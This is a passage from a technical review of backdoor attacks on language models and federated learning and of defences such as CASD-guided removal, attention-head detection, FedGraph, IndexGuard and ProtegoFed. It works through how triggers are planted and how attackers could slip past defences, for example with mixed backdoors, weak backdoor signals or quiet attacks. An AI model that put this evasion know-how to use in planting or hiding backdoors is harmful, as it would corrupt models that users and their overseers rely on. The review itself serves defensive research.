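Suppose a model has three components, and D consists of prompts with the French trigger. Removing the French backdoor changes the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Removing the German one changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the CASD between the two removals is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. Removing the "BOB" backdoor changes them by 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so its CASD from the French removal is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. The German removal is therefore much closer to the French removal, which is the one needed for D.

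In the experiments, a backdoor stayed active until the CASD fell to a threshold, then weakened sharply. For the French backdoor on Llama 3.1, successful removals ended with a CASD below 300. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95.

This correlation may not show what causes suppression, because a low CASD could also be a result of it. Once a model stops switching to French, its activations at the last token will resemble those of a model from which the French backdoor was deliberately removed. CASD also ignores the direction of each change, so two removals could change a component in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero. A defender cannot compute CASD for an unknown backdoor, because it requires prompts with the target trigger and a successful removal for comparison.

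Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared three-word format may explain part of the effect. When they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. They also found suppression across training stages. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing a lower-case backdoor planted later weakened both. Of their tests, this is the closest to what a defender would do, because the known backdoor was planted after the unknown ones.

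### A removed trigger is not proof of a repaired model

A defender can easily check that a backdoor they planted is gone, but its removal does not guarantee that the attacker's backdoor is gone too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a counterexample in a text retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query. The defender's planted association worked 100% of the time after planting and 0% after unlearning, yet the original backdoor persisted.

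Knowing a trigger for the backdoor may not be enough to remove it either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched image classifiers for alternative triggers that set off an existing backdoor, then trained the classifiers to ignore them. The attack success rate stayed above 95% for three of the attacks on one standard dataset. Language models may behave differently, but they could also respond to more than one version of a trigger.

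A low attack success rate can also hide a change in what the trigger does. *Don't Shift the Trigger* shows that gradient ascent, which removes a backdoor by increasing the model's error on the attacker's answers, can leave the trigger pushing inputs into a different wrong class. Locphylax redirects the trigger on purpose, so that after its planting stage the attacker's trigger produces "What can I say". Tests of a repair should therefore measure whether the model answers triggered prompts correctly, as well as whether it stops giving the attacker's answer. Kim and Lee did this when they varied the number of triggers. With four triggers, the small Qwen3 model followed 69% to 79% of triggered instructions correctly.

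### Detecting triggers from attention heads

Another approach is to look for triggers while the model is in use. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, describes a way to do this by checking for unusual agreement between attention heads, which assign weights to the words of the prompt while the model writes its answer. Different heads tend to focus on different words in ordinary text, but many focus on the same words when a trigger is present, perhaps because the trigger alone is enough to determine the answer.

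In three backdoored Llama 2 models, the 99th percentile of cosine similarity between heads' attention weights was between 0.89 and 0.93 for clean inputs and between 0.97 and 0.995 for triggered ones. One of the three triggers was a sentence structure, so the higher similarity is not limited to inserted words.

When an input looks suspicious, the method gives each head a safety score:

S = 1 − [α · s + (1 − α) · g]

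Here s is the head's highest similarity to any other head, and g is its influence on the model's error, scaled so that the largest value is 1. With α at 0.5, a head with s = 0.98 and g = 0.8 has a score of 0.11, which would count as suspicious if the threshold were 0.2, because it falls below it. The defender then trains suspicious heads to imitate the average attention of the safe ones and fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads.

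The method lowered attack success rates from 76% to almost 100% before repair to 9% to 30% afterwards. Some of the remaining "successes" in the classification tests are probably ordinary mistakes, since the repaired models also misclassified 8% to 22% of clean inputs. Among the tests with written answers, the method beat GraCeFul, the gradient filter for pooled data, in all six refusal tests, but GraCeFul did better in five of the six where the trigger changed the sentiment of the answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that such a trigger affects word choice throughout a response and so causes less concentrated attention.

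The similarity figures are promising for detection, but the main results don't include how often the detector misses a trigger or flags an ordinary prompt. The detector also cannot find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. An organisation that answers each prompt immediately could be harmed before it repairs the model, so the method fits better where prompts can wait to be processed in batches.

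### Repairing a federated model

Server-side repair of federated language models predates most of these methods. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that the server fine-tune the combined LoRA adapter on safety data after the last round. They studied an attack without a trigger, in which three of ten clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In one test, the attack reduced the share of responses that an automated judge rated safe from 66% to 26%. Six defences that act during aggregation, including Krum and FoolsGold, raised it to at most 28%.

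The repair used 1,000 examples. The share of safe responses rose to 44% when the server took the examples from existing datasets, 73% when the federated model generated them, and 84% when another language model did. A server can therefore obtain useful training material without access to clients' data. But this attack had changed the model's behaviour on ordinary harmful requests, which the repair data could cover. That data would not contain a hidden trigger, and in the Locphylax experiments, fine-tuning on clean data alone left most backdoors working.

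The server could combine the two ideas by generating clean examples and adding known triggers to some of them. Locphylax would suit this better than MB-Defense, whose triggers have to be in the training data from the start, because in a federation that data belongs to the clients. Honest clients could add the triggers themselves, but malicious clients would then learn what they were. Fine-mixing is another option, because a federation that trains LoRA adapters still has the original pretrained weights. However, in Kim and Lee's tests on Llama 2, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time after fine-mixing.

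If training continues after a repair, malicious clients can plant the backdoor again. New backdoors took hold within a few rounds in the IndexGuard experiments, so a single repair might not last long. Repairing the model after every round would take more computation and could damage its normal abilities. It would also send attackers a repaired model each time, which they could use to test their trigger. A repair after the final round avoids these problems, but federations that update their models regularly would need to repeat the repair before each release.

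Nobody appears to have published a test in which a server removes a backdoor that malicious clients planted in a language model. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), the closest work, adapts an existing removal method to federated learning, but it fine-tunes the global model on a small clean dataset, which the server may not have.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for server data, but only for image classifiers. During training, each client looks for suspicious images in its own data and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server averages the generators, uses the result to produce artificial suspicious images, and trains the finished model to give every class the same probability for these images. With up to 40% of clients malicious, this lowered the attack success rate to as little as 3.88%. But the method assumes that malicious clients train their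 generators honestly, and its target of equal probabilities has no obvious equivalent for written answers, since a model that gave every token the same probability would produce gibberish.

Clients could also repair their own copies of the final model. They have clean data that the server lacks, and other clients cannot tamper with a copy after it leaves the federation. *When the Aggregator Cheats* tests this against a malicious server that had planted an advertising backdoor in a medical question-answering model. Fine-tuning on a client's own clean data gradually suppressed the backdoor, although the attack was not designed to survive further training. A client could add known triggers to its local training, as in Locphylax, but it would have no direct way to check that the attacker's trigger had stopped working.

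## Attacks that use several triggers

FedGraph and IndexGuard both rely on malicious clients resembling one another, so attackers could try to evade them by each planting a different backdoor. A test against a "multi-trigger" attack may not cover this case, because researchers use that name and similar ones for several designs, and in most of them the attackers still share a goal.

### Four designs

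The table shows how three malicious clients could use the words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" in each design.

| Design | Triggers in each attacker's data | Target behaviour | What should set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative triggers | Any one of the three words | Same for all attackers | Any one word |
| Composite trigger | All three words together | Same for all attackers | All three words, and nothing less |
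| Split trigger | One word per attacker | Same for all attackers | All three words together |
| Different backdoors | One word per attacker | Different for each attacker | Each attacker's own word |

The attackers all train on the same kind of poisoned data if they use alternative triggers or a composite trigger, but each trains on different data if they use a split trigger or different backdoors. They can also mix these designs, for example by using unrelated triggers for the same target behaviour.

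### Several triggers with one goal

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on alternative triggers (the MTBA attack) and on a composite trigger (CTBA). In MTBA, if each attacker had 60 poisoned examples, each would have about 20 with each trigger word, and all of them teach the model the same behaviour. The triggers vary within each client's data but hardly at all between clients, so the attackers' updates should still be similar, and the test does not challenge FedGraph's central assumption.

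FedGraph detected 92.5% of MTBA attackers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 95% and 1.7% for attackers using the single trigger word "BadMagic". When all clients' data had the same distribution, detection of MTBA fell to 76%, while it stayed above 90% for the other four attacks. Mixing the triggers may make attackers slightly less alike, but the evidence is one result from one task.

Chen and colleagues describe the CTBA backdoor as active only when all three words appear. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks that involve several clients, give a precise version of this condition. For a trigger with k parts, they require

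ASR(all k parts) ≥ τ, and ASR(S) ≤ ε for every smaller set of parts S

ASR is the attack success rate, τ is a high rate and ε is a low one. To show that a three-word trigger is truly composite, meaning that it works only when all three words are present, a tester would have to try each word alone, each pair and the full set. The FedGraph results cover only prompts with all three words or none. The printed training examples follow the same pattern, so the model had little reason to learn that one or two words should have no effect. It is therefore unknown whether CTBA produced a true composite trigger. This matters little for FedGraph, which detected 97.5% of the CTBA attackers, because they again shared both a trigger and a target.

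### One trigger split among clients

Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack in 2020 for image classifiers. Each of four malicious clients trains on one piece of a visual pattern, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern as the trigger. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was more effective and harder to detect than one in which a single attacker trains on the whole pattern.

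That comparison changes two things at once, because the split attack also has four attackers instead of one. Suppose a lone attacker with the whole trigger succeeds 40% of the time, four attackers with the whole trigger succeed 85% of the time, and four attackers with one piece each succeed 80% of the time. The extra attackers add 45 percentage points, and splitting the trigger takes away 5. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the net gain of 40 points to splitting.

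Lian and colleagues found no earlier study that included the middle case, so they tested it in 875 training runs. Adding attackers always raised the success rate, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had equal tuning. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image, but not in the compact layout of the original attack.

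In models trained on separate pieces of the trigger, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole pattern's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. A split trigger therefore works much like a set of alternative triggers rather than a composite one, and a defender who tests only the whole pattern could miss pieces that work on their own.

Splitting the trigger did not help attackers get past the server in these experiments. The defences that filter updates treated split and whole triggers alike, perhaps because all the attackers still had the same target label. However, all the experiments used patches in images. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dogani and colleagues, who designed IndexGuard, tested a trigger split among clients, so it is unclear how similar the attackers' updates would be in a language model.

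### Four unrelated backdoors against FedGraph

Chen and colleagues did not test attackers with different backdoors either, but their rules are simple enough to work through by hand, so the following example is a calculation. FedGraph links clients whose updates have a similarity above 0.8 and accepts the majority group of clients with similar positions in the resulting graph.

Suppose four of ten clients are malicious, and each has its own trigger and target. Assume that none of their updates has a similarity above 0.8 with any other client's. Each attacker then has no links and the fingerprint (0, 0, 0). The outcome depends on the honest clients:

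| | No honest clients linked | Three honest clients linked | All six honest clients linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links per honest client | 0 | 2 for three clients, 0 for three | 5 |
| Clients accepted | All ten | Four attackers, three honest | Six honest |
| Attackers' share of the average | 40% | 57% | 0% |

When no honest clients are linked, all ten fingerprints are identical and the server flags nobody. When all six are linked, each attacker has five fewer links than an honest client, so the attackers stand out more than they would with a shared backdoor, where the difference is two. Both arrangements of honest clients appear in the fingerprints that Chen and colleagues published.

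The case in between is the worst for the defender. Three similar hospitals form a small linked group, while the other three honest clients are unlinked and look exactly like the four attackers. These seven unlinked clients are the majority, so the server rejects the three hospitals, which increases the attackers' influence.

Some indirect evidence supports this reasoning. A lone attacker is in much the same position as each of the four attackers above, because it has no accomplice with a similar update. When Chen and colleagues tested a single attacker, FedGraph's detection rate was between 30% and 40% for all five attacks, and it wrongly flagged about 12% of honest clients. With two attackers who shared a backdoor, the detection rate rose to between 80% and 90%. The single-attacker rates probably rest on only ten decisions per attack, but the difference is large and consistent. It suggests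 that FedGraph detects attackers mostly by their resemblance to one another, and catches an isolated attacker only in rounds when the honest clients happen to be linked.

### IndexGuard's rule for mixed triggers

IndexGuard compares lists of the adapter parameters that changed most on each client. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with different triggers may form several small groups that its usual rule would miss. They therefore tested a variant in which the server also measures each group's affinity, meaning its members' average overlap with the members of the largest group G_b:

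Aff(G, G_b) = average of overlap(i, j) over all i in G and j in G_b

The server rejects a smaller group if its members are unusually similar to one another, as before, or if its affinity is at least a set margin below the median for the smaller groups. In both cases, the group must have at least two members and stay within the usual size limit. If no group meets these conditions, the server rejects the group with the lowest affinity.

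The fallback would do harm when every client is honest. Clustering always produces the requested number of groups, so the server would reject at least one honest group in every round. It could repeatedly reject a hospital with unusual patients.

The fallback may also do too little against several attacking groups. Suppose three smaller groups have affinities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22, and none has unusually similar members. The median is 0.23, so with any margin above 0.01 the server would flag none of them and fall back on rejecting the last group. If all three were malicious, two would remain. An attacker who ended up alone in a group would also escape both main conditions, which apply only to groups of two or more.

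The defender must also choose the number of groups in advance. Dogani and colleagues use two for attacks with a shared trigger and more when several kinds of attack are present. With two groups, the affinity condition can never apply, because the only smaller group sets the median. A server that doesn't know what attacks it faces would have no basis for choosing between these settings. Always using the variant would avoid the choice, but the server would then reject honest clients whenever there was no attack.

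### What the mixed-trigger test found

Dogani and colleagues divided the malicious clients among two or three kinds of trigger. The last column below is an inference from their published figures.

| Triggers | Accuracy | AUC | Attackers missed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, sentence structure | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Fixed sentence, rare word | 96.67% | 0.944 | 1 |
| All three | 93.3% | 0.888 | 2 |
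| Rare word, sentence structure | 90% | 0.833 | 3 |

AUC calculated from accept-or-reject decisions equals the average of the detection rate and the share of honest clients accepted. In a federation of 30 clients with nine attackers, missing three attackers and accepting every honest client would give an AUC of (6/9 + 1)/2 = 0.833 and an accuracy of 27/30 = 90%. The other rows match in the same way, so each result appears to come from a single round of screening.

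On this reading, the variant worked fairly well. Even in the worst case, it detected two-thirds of the attackers, rejected no honest clients and reduced the attackers' share of the average from 30% to 12.5%. But the rows differ by only one to three clients, too few to show which combination is hardest. The server missed fewer attackers with all three triggers than with one of the pairs, which does not fit Dogani and colleagues' conclusion that more varied attacks are harder to cluster. They do not report how the usual rule performed on these attacks, so the variant's benefit is unknown.

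The attackers probably all aimed for the same label. In the standard set-up, every trigger leads to one label ("World" for news articles and "positive" for film reviews), and Dogani and colleagues describe no change for this test. Attackers with different target labels might have even less in common, but the defender would then face several separate backdoors.

### Do mixed triggers weaken the attack?

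Dogani and colleagues argue that mixed triggers are a lesser threat because averaging dilutes each backdoor. They tested three attackers among ten clients, with no defence and a poison rate of 10%. When all three attackers used the same fixed sentence as their trigger, the success rate reached nearly 99% within nine rounds. When one used the sentence, one a rare word and one a sentence structure, the average success rate was only 33% by the tenth round.

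This comparison has the same problem as the early tests of split triggers. Three attackers trained the shared backdoor, but only one trained each backdoor in the mixed test. Finding out whether different backdoors weaken each other would also require a test with one attacker among nine honest clients. If that attacker did no better than each attacker in the mixed test, the number of attackers per backdoor would explain the whole difference.

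The average also does not show how successful each attacker was. A rate of 33% could mean that all three backdoors worked a third of the time, or that one worked 90% of the time and the other two worked 5% of the time. An attacker who wants only one backdoor to work would be satisfied with the second result.

The mixed test was also short, at ten rounds. In another experiment by Dogani and colleagues, two of ten clients used the fixed sentence with a poison rate of 5%, and the success rate approached 100% during a run of 30 rounds. If clients have equal amounts of data, two attackers at 5% contribute as much poison per round as the one attacker at 10% that each trigger had in the mixed test. Spreading poison over two clients may help the attack somewhat, and other triggers may be harder to learn than the fixed sentence. Even so, a low success rate after ten rounds is weak evidence that the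 attack would fail in a longer run.

Chen and colleagues also found that lone attackers were weak. Without a defence, one attacker among ten clients made the model insult the user 37% of the time with the composite trigger and 13% with "BadMagic", but never with the other three attacks. With FedGraph, the rate never exceeded about 1%, even though the server usually failed to flag the attacker. A single attacker therefore seems to pose little danger, at least in a short run, since these tests also apparently lasted only ten rounds.

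### Attackers who do not cooperate

Attackers could plant different backdoors because they are unaware of one another. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of competing companies that train a shared recommendation model, where one company tries to make the model favour its own products. If several companies did this independently, each would have its own trigger and target.

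Their experiments on image classifiers show how much persistence matters. A lone attacker who was among the ten participants in every round, and did not enlarge its updates, reached average success rates of 86% to 99% on four datasets over 200 rounds. Dogani and colleagues' mixed test also had one attacker per backdoor, but over only 10 rounds. The models and data were very different, and the attack on the image classifiers began only after they had finished learning their main task, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

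One-off attacks were much less durable. Eight attackers acted ten rounds apart, and each enlarged a single update by a factor of 100. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first but had nearly disappeared by the time the next attacker acted. Thirty rounds after the attacks ended, the average success rate was between 1% and 28%. On one dataset the attacks also ruined the model, leaving its ordinary accuracy at only 0.5%.

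Attackers with different targets can also interfere with each other. *Act in Collusion* (2024) describes a test in which each malicious client placed a white block in a different part of the image and used a different target label. The attack failed, which the paper attributes to conflicts between the malicious updates rather than a lack of poisoned data. This supports the idea that mixed backdoors can weaken one another, but it may not explain the IndexGuard result, because the target there was probably the same.

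Better attack methods seem able to avoid conflicts between triggers. *Act in Collusion* designs its triggers and training to reduce these conflicts, which requires the attackers to cooperate. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) presents Mirage, a method for attackers who do not cooperate. Its premise is that earlier attacks interfere with each other because they build similar internal patterns for different targets. With Mirage, each attacker makes triggered inputs look to the model like ordinary examples of the target class. The reported success rate averaged more than 97% despite existing defences and remained above 90% after 900 rounds.

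Dilution may protect against simple attacks and in short runs, but relying on it as a general protection is risky because Mirage shows that attackers can overcome it in classifiers. Mirage's method could be difficult to adapt to language models that write free text, because they have no fixed set of classes to imitate.

### When different backdoors help the defender

ProtegoFed has each honest client remove poisoned examples from its own data, guided by a global centroid that represents the largest group of clients. Different backdoors can be easier for this method to handle than a shared one.

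Zhao and colleagues tested a federation in which 40% of the clients had a poison rate of 10% and the other 60% had a poison rate of 70%. Half of the more heavily poisoned clients had data from one attacking party and half from another, and the two parties used different triggers and target outputs. If all clients had equal amounts of data, 46% of the examples in the federation would be poisoned.

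In a federation of ten clients, this would mean four centroids from clean data, three from one kind of poison and three from the other. The server treats the largest group as clean, and the four clean centroids outnumber each group of three. If both parties had planted the same backdoor, the six poisoned centroids would probably have formed the largest group. The server would then have sent every client a poisoned reference point, and the clients would have kept the poisoned data and deleted the clean data.

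The results depended almost entirely on the global centroid:

| | Poisoned examples found | Share of deleted examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Without global correction | 11.1% | 22.7% |
| With global correction | 98.8% | 99.6% |

The low figures without correction are close to what would happen if each client deleted everything outside its largest cluster. The mostly clean clients would find all their poison, but the other clients would keep theirs and delete their clean data. Together, the clients would find 4 of the 46 percentage points of poison, or about 9%.

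The correction is impressive, but the clean group's lead in this test was small. If 30% of clients had mostly clean data and each attacking party dominated 35%, a poisoned group would be the largest. The server must also separate the two kinds of poison when it clusters the centroids. Two parties with different triggers but similar target outputs might produce similar gradients, which could then be grouped into a single majority cluster. The test shows that ProtegoFed can separate the two kinds of poison from clean data, but Zhao and colleagues do not report attack success rates for it, so it does not show how dangerous either backdoor would have been without the defence.

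## Subtle triggers, weak signals and attackers who know the defence

Attackers can also try to avoid detection by making a backdoor subtle. In this field, "subtle" can mean either that people reading the text would not notice the trigger or that the attack barely changes the update a malicious client sends. A backdoor can be subtle in one sense but not the other.

### Two meanings of "subtle"

The nonsense word "BadMagic" stands out in a film review, but most readers would overlook the word "Firstly", a mention of the year or a particular sentence structure. Such subtle triggers are harder to catch for a person who checks training data or a filter that looks for odd words. Their subtlety has no direct effect on FedGraph, whose server receives only adapter updates, on IndexGuard, whose server receives only lists of parameter positions, or on ProtegoFed, whose clients cluster gradients. It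 can help an attacker evade these defences only if the trigger also leaves a weaker or less regular trace in those updates, positions or gradients.

Learning to recognise a writing style may change more parameters than learning a single word, which could make the attack easier to detect, but it may also change each parameter less, which could make it harder. The best available evidence comes from studies that vary only the trigger.

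### Results by trigger type

Dogani and colleagues found that the rare word was the hardest trigger for IndexGuard to detect on news articles, at every poison rate, share of attackers, federation size and level of unevenness they tried. It is also one of the easiest triggers for a person to spot. They call it one of the stealthier triggers and suggest that it leaves a weaker, sparser imprint in the adapter, which is the second meaning of subtle. On two sets of film reviews, the biblical style was the hardest to detect, with accuracies of 99.3% and 98.7%. The differences between triggers were mostly below three percentage points, so the kind of trigger mattered little for either news articles or film reviews.

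All the triggers in the FedGraph tests were fixed strings, although the phrases about the date and OpenAI look more natural than a nonsense word. The table compares Chen and colleagues' detection rates with how often each attack made an undefended Llama 2 model insult the user.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three words together | 92% | 97.5% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 81% | 100% |
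| "BadMagic" | 71% | 95% |
| Any one of three words | 53% | 92.5% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 44% | 92.5% |

The natural-looking phrase "Discussing OpenAI" was easier to detect than "BadMagic". Detection seems to rise more with the strength of the attack than with the visibility of the trigger, perhaps because a strong backdoor pulls the attackers' updates further in a shared direction. Five attacks are too few to establish this, and the detection rates are close together.

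An inconspicuous trigger need not weaken an attack. Zhao, Hu and Liu compared "Firstly" with a set of nonsense strings on a second dataset of simple factual questions, again poisoning a tenth of the training data. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with either trigger. On Llama 2, it succeeded 95% of the time with "Firstly" and 93% with the nonsense strings. The drawback for the attacker is that honest users will sometimes type an ordinary word, see the target behaviour and perhaps report it.

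### How a weak signal disappears

An attack that is subtle in the second sense threatens these defences more directly. Zhao, Hu and Liu describe the update of a client with poisoned data as a mixture:

Δ ≈ (1 − λ)Δ_task + λΔ_backdoor + noise

Here λ is the backdoor's contribution to the update. A simple calculation shows what happens to similarity as λ shrinks. Ignore the noise, give every part a length of 1, and assume that all attackers share the same backdoor part, which is unrelated to the task. If c is the similarity between the task parts of any two clients, then

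cos(attacker, attacker) = [(1 − λ)²c + λ²] / [(1 − λ)² + λ²]

cos(attacker, honest) = (1 − λ)c / √[(1 − λ)² + λ²]

With four attackers, six honest clients and FedGraph's similarity threshold of 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Similarity of task parts, c | Backdoor contribution, λ | Two attackers | Attacker and honest client | FedGraph's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | Rejects the attackers |
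| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | Accepts all ten |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0 | Rejects the attackers |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Accepts all ten |

A small backdoor contribution lets the attackers blend into the honest group when honest clients are alike. If honest clients are unrelated, the attackers lose their links to one another and look like four more unrelated clients, and FedGraph can find them only if λ exceeds two-thirds.

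Poisoned examples produce large gradients early in training, so their contribution λ can be well above the poison rate, which is their share of the data. Moderately lowering the poison rate may therefore do little to hide an attack. The attack would be harder to detect if the rate were very low or the model had already learned the backdoor.

### Where FedGraph weakens

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with data ranging from very uneven to identically distributed. Its average detection rate was 98% at Dirichlet parameters of 10 and 100, but 85% at 0.1, where the data was most uneven. Most of the drop came from the date trigger, "Current year: 2024". The server detected only 56% of the attackers using that trigger and wrongly flagged 15% of honest clients.

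The backdoor still had a 0% success rate in that test with FedGraph, compared with 41% without it. But when the data was identically distributed, the server detected 91% of the attackers who used "Discussing OpenAI", and the phrase still triggered an insult 12% of the time. A detection rate averaged over a whole run may hide when the misses occurred. An attacker who gets through in the last few rounds could do more damage than one who gets through early, because updates from honest clients have less time to undo the effect.

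Very uneven data made detection harder but the attacks themselves somewhat weaker. Without a defence, the average success rate was 56% at a parameter of 0.1 and 73% at 100. Chen and colleagues also conclude that uneven data makes attacks stronger, which contradicts these figures. Their text gives the success rate at 0.1 as 62%, but that is the figure for 0.5.

FedGraph's clearest failure came with three attackers instead of four. The server detected only 17% of the attackers who used the date trigger. It kept an average of 2.5 attackers and 6.7 honest clients per round, so attackers made up 27% of the clients it kept, compared with 30% if it had accepted everyone. The attack succeeded 34% of the time with FedGraph and 31% without it. Chen and colleagues do not explain this result. For the other four triggers, the server detected between 73% and 80% of the attackers, and no attack succeeded.

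The date trigger also accounted for two of the three backdoors that survived on Llama 2 in the main experiments, so its one poor run may not have been bad luck. Its position at the start of the prompt does not explain the defence's weakness against it, because "Discussing OpenAI" appears in the same place. The date trigger was the weakest of the five attacks in the main insult test, so its attackers' updates may have been less alike. If so, they could fall below the similarity threshold in some federations but not others.

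IndexGuard's results with few attackers look better but are harder to interpret. Dogani and colleagues' smallest test group was two attackers in a federation of 40, or 5%. Accuracy was 97.6% for the rare-word trigger, or about one mistake per screening, but accepting every client would have been 95% accurate. If every mistake were a missed attacker, the server would have missed nearly half of them, although the AUC of 0.993 means that it ranked most attackers as more suspicious than honest clients.

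### Does stealth cost effectiveness?

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who knows how FedGraph works and tries to hide by using fewer clients or less poison. They argue that these changes make the attack harder to detect but also less effective, and they support this with two sets of tests. The first varies how many of the ten clients are malicious. The averages below cover the five triggers, and the row for four attackers comes from the main experiments.

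| Malicious clients | Average success, no defence | Average detection rate | Highest success with FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 1% |
| 2 | 16% | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | 38% | 65% | 34% |
| 4 | 68% | 95.5% | 0% |

The second varies the poison rate, with four attackers throughout:

| Poison rate | Average success, no defence | Average detection rate | Highest success with FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
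| 20% | 28% | 86.5% | 1% |
| 40% | 53% | 85.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 59% | 92.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 75% | 94% | 0% |

(Chen and colleagues give the first average in the second table as 38%, but their five results average 28%.)

The poison-rate results support the paper's argument well. Reducing the rate from 80% to 20% cut the attackers' success by more than 60% but lowered detection by only 7.5 percentage points.

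Attackers also could not make up for lost influence by enlarging their updates. When Chen and colleagues doubled the size of malicious updates, the shared model collapsed and repeated "2024" over and over, which any user would notice. The larger size would not make the updates easier for FedGraph to detect, because FedGraph compares only their directions.

The results for different numbers of attackers are less convincing. The 10% average for a lone attacker includes the 37% reached with the three-word combination, which is uncertain because the same trigger reached only 24% with two attackers. "Discussing OpenAI" varied even more, with success rates of 0%, 36%, 4% and 81% for one, two, three and four attackers. With so much variation, neither the 37% nor the zeros reliably estimate what a lone attacker could achieve.

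FedGraph stopped this lone attacker even though it accepted 60% of the attacker's updates. Blocking the other 40% may have been enough in a run of about ten rounds. At that rate, the attacker would need about 17 rounds to get ten updates through. Honest training in the extra rounds might weaken the backdoor, but a test of that length would show whether FedGraph had stopped the attack or only delayed it.

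The trade-off is a tendency in these tests, with at least one clear exception. Three attackers using the date trigger were much harder to detect than two or four attackers using the same trigger, and their success rate was no lower than without the defence.

A weak attack may also need more time. In the IndexGuard experiment with two attackers among ten clients, the attack came close to complete success within 30 rounds with only 1% of the federation's examples poisoned, assuming the clients had equal amounts of data. In Chen and colleagues' test with the lowest poison rate, the figure was 8%, yet average success was only 28%. The tasks and the amount of local training also differed, so poison and time do not explain the whole gap. Still, runs of ten rounds at poison rates of 20% or more are weak evidence that low rates are harmless.

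IndexGuard handled low poison rates better than this argument implies. Its accuracy on news articles was between 98.1% and 99.6% at a poison rate of 5%, and between 99.8% and 100% at 20%. Attackers were slightly harder to detect when they used less poison, but they were still easy to find at 5%, which can be enough to plant a nearly perfect backdoor. These results assume truthful reports.

An attacker who can poison many clients' data can use less poison in each, keeping the signal weak and still getting a strong backdoor. Zhao, Hu and Liu found that the lowest poison rate that gave a 60% success rate fell as the share of affected clients rose. A rate of 2% was enough when every client was affected.

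Krum and FreqFed failed only when more than half of the clients were affected, so such an attacker may benefit more from the loss of a clean majority than from the weaker signal in each update.

### Quiet attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have spent longer studying attackers who adapt to defences in image classification than in language-model training. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many attacks and defences under the same conditions, because earlier papers had used different numbers of attackers, poison rates and levels of unevenness in the data across clients. In its tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the server chose 10 of 100 clients at random in each round. Ten of the 100 were malicious, and each poisoned 20 of every 64 of its training examples.

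They compared a loud attack, in which all the attackers acted in a single round and greatly enlarged their updates, with a quiet one. In the quiet attack, which ran over 300 rounds, the attackers sent updates of ordinary size whenever the server chose them. The table shows the average attack success rate for a fixed pattern. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.

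| Defence | Loud attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Limit on update length | 0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Without a defence, the quiet attack was less successful than the loud one, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument. But it did far better than the loud one against the length limit and the trimmed mean. Stealth can therefore make an attack more effective when a defence is in place, which is the case that matters to an attacker who expects one. Against Krum, the loud attack did better. Its enlarged updates were close to one another, so Krum tended to select one of them, whereas it rarely selected an update from the quiet attackers.

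The ordinary size of the quiet attack's updates seems to explain its success against defences such as the trimmed mean better than a low poison rate, which is the explanation Dao and colleagues give. Almost a third of each attacker's examples were poisoned, six times the rate in the main IndexGuard experiments.

FLAME also did badly here, detecting 11.5% of the quiet attackers. Only 4% of the clients it flagged were malicious, which is worse than flagging at random. The attack success rate rose from 58% to 84%. The image model had fewer than 20 million parameters, which is further evidence that model size does not fully explain FLAME's failure in the FedGraph experiments.

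### Neurotoxin, 3DFed and A3FL

Three well-known attacks on federated learning adapt in different ways. Neurotoxin is designed to make a backdoor last after the attackers leave, and 3DFed is designed to get malicious updates past the server's filters. A3FL adapts the trigger to the shared model so that the backdoor keeps working as training continues.

Dao and colleagues found problems in the published evidence for all three attacks. Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it. The 3DFed code implemented one of the defences it was compared with incorrectly, which made that defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. The A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. These attacks still deserve attention, but their original success rates probably overstate the danger.

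Neurotoxin also worked less well when the attackers had different training data, which made their updates point in different directions. This gives some support to the idea behind FedGraph, since it suggests that attackers benefit from acting alike. It also shows that attackers with a common goal do not always send similar updates.

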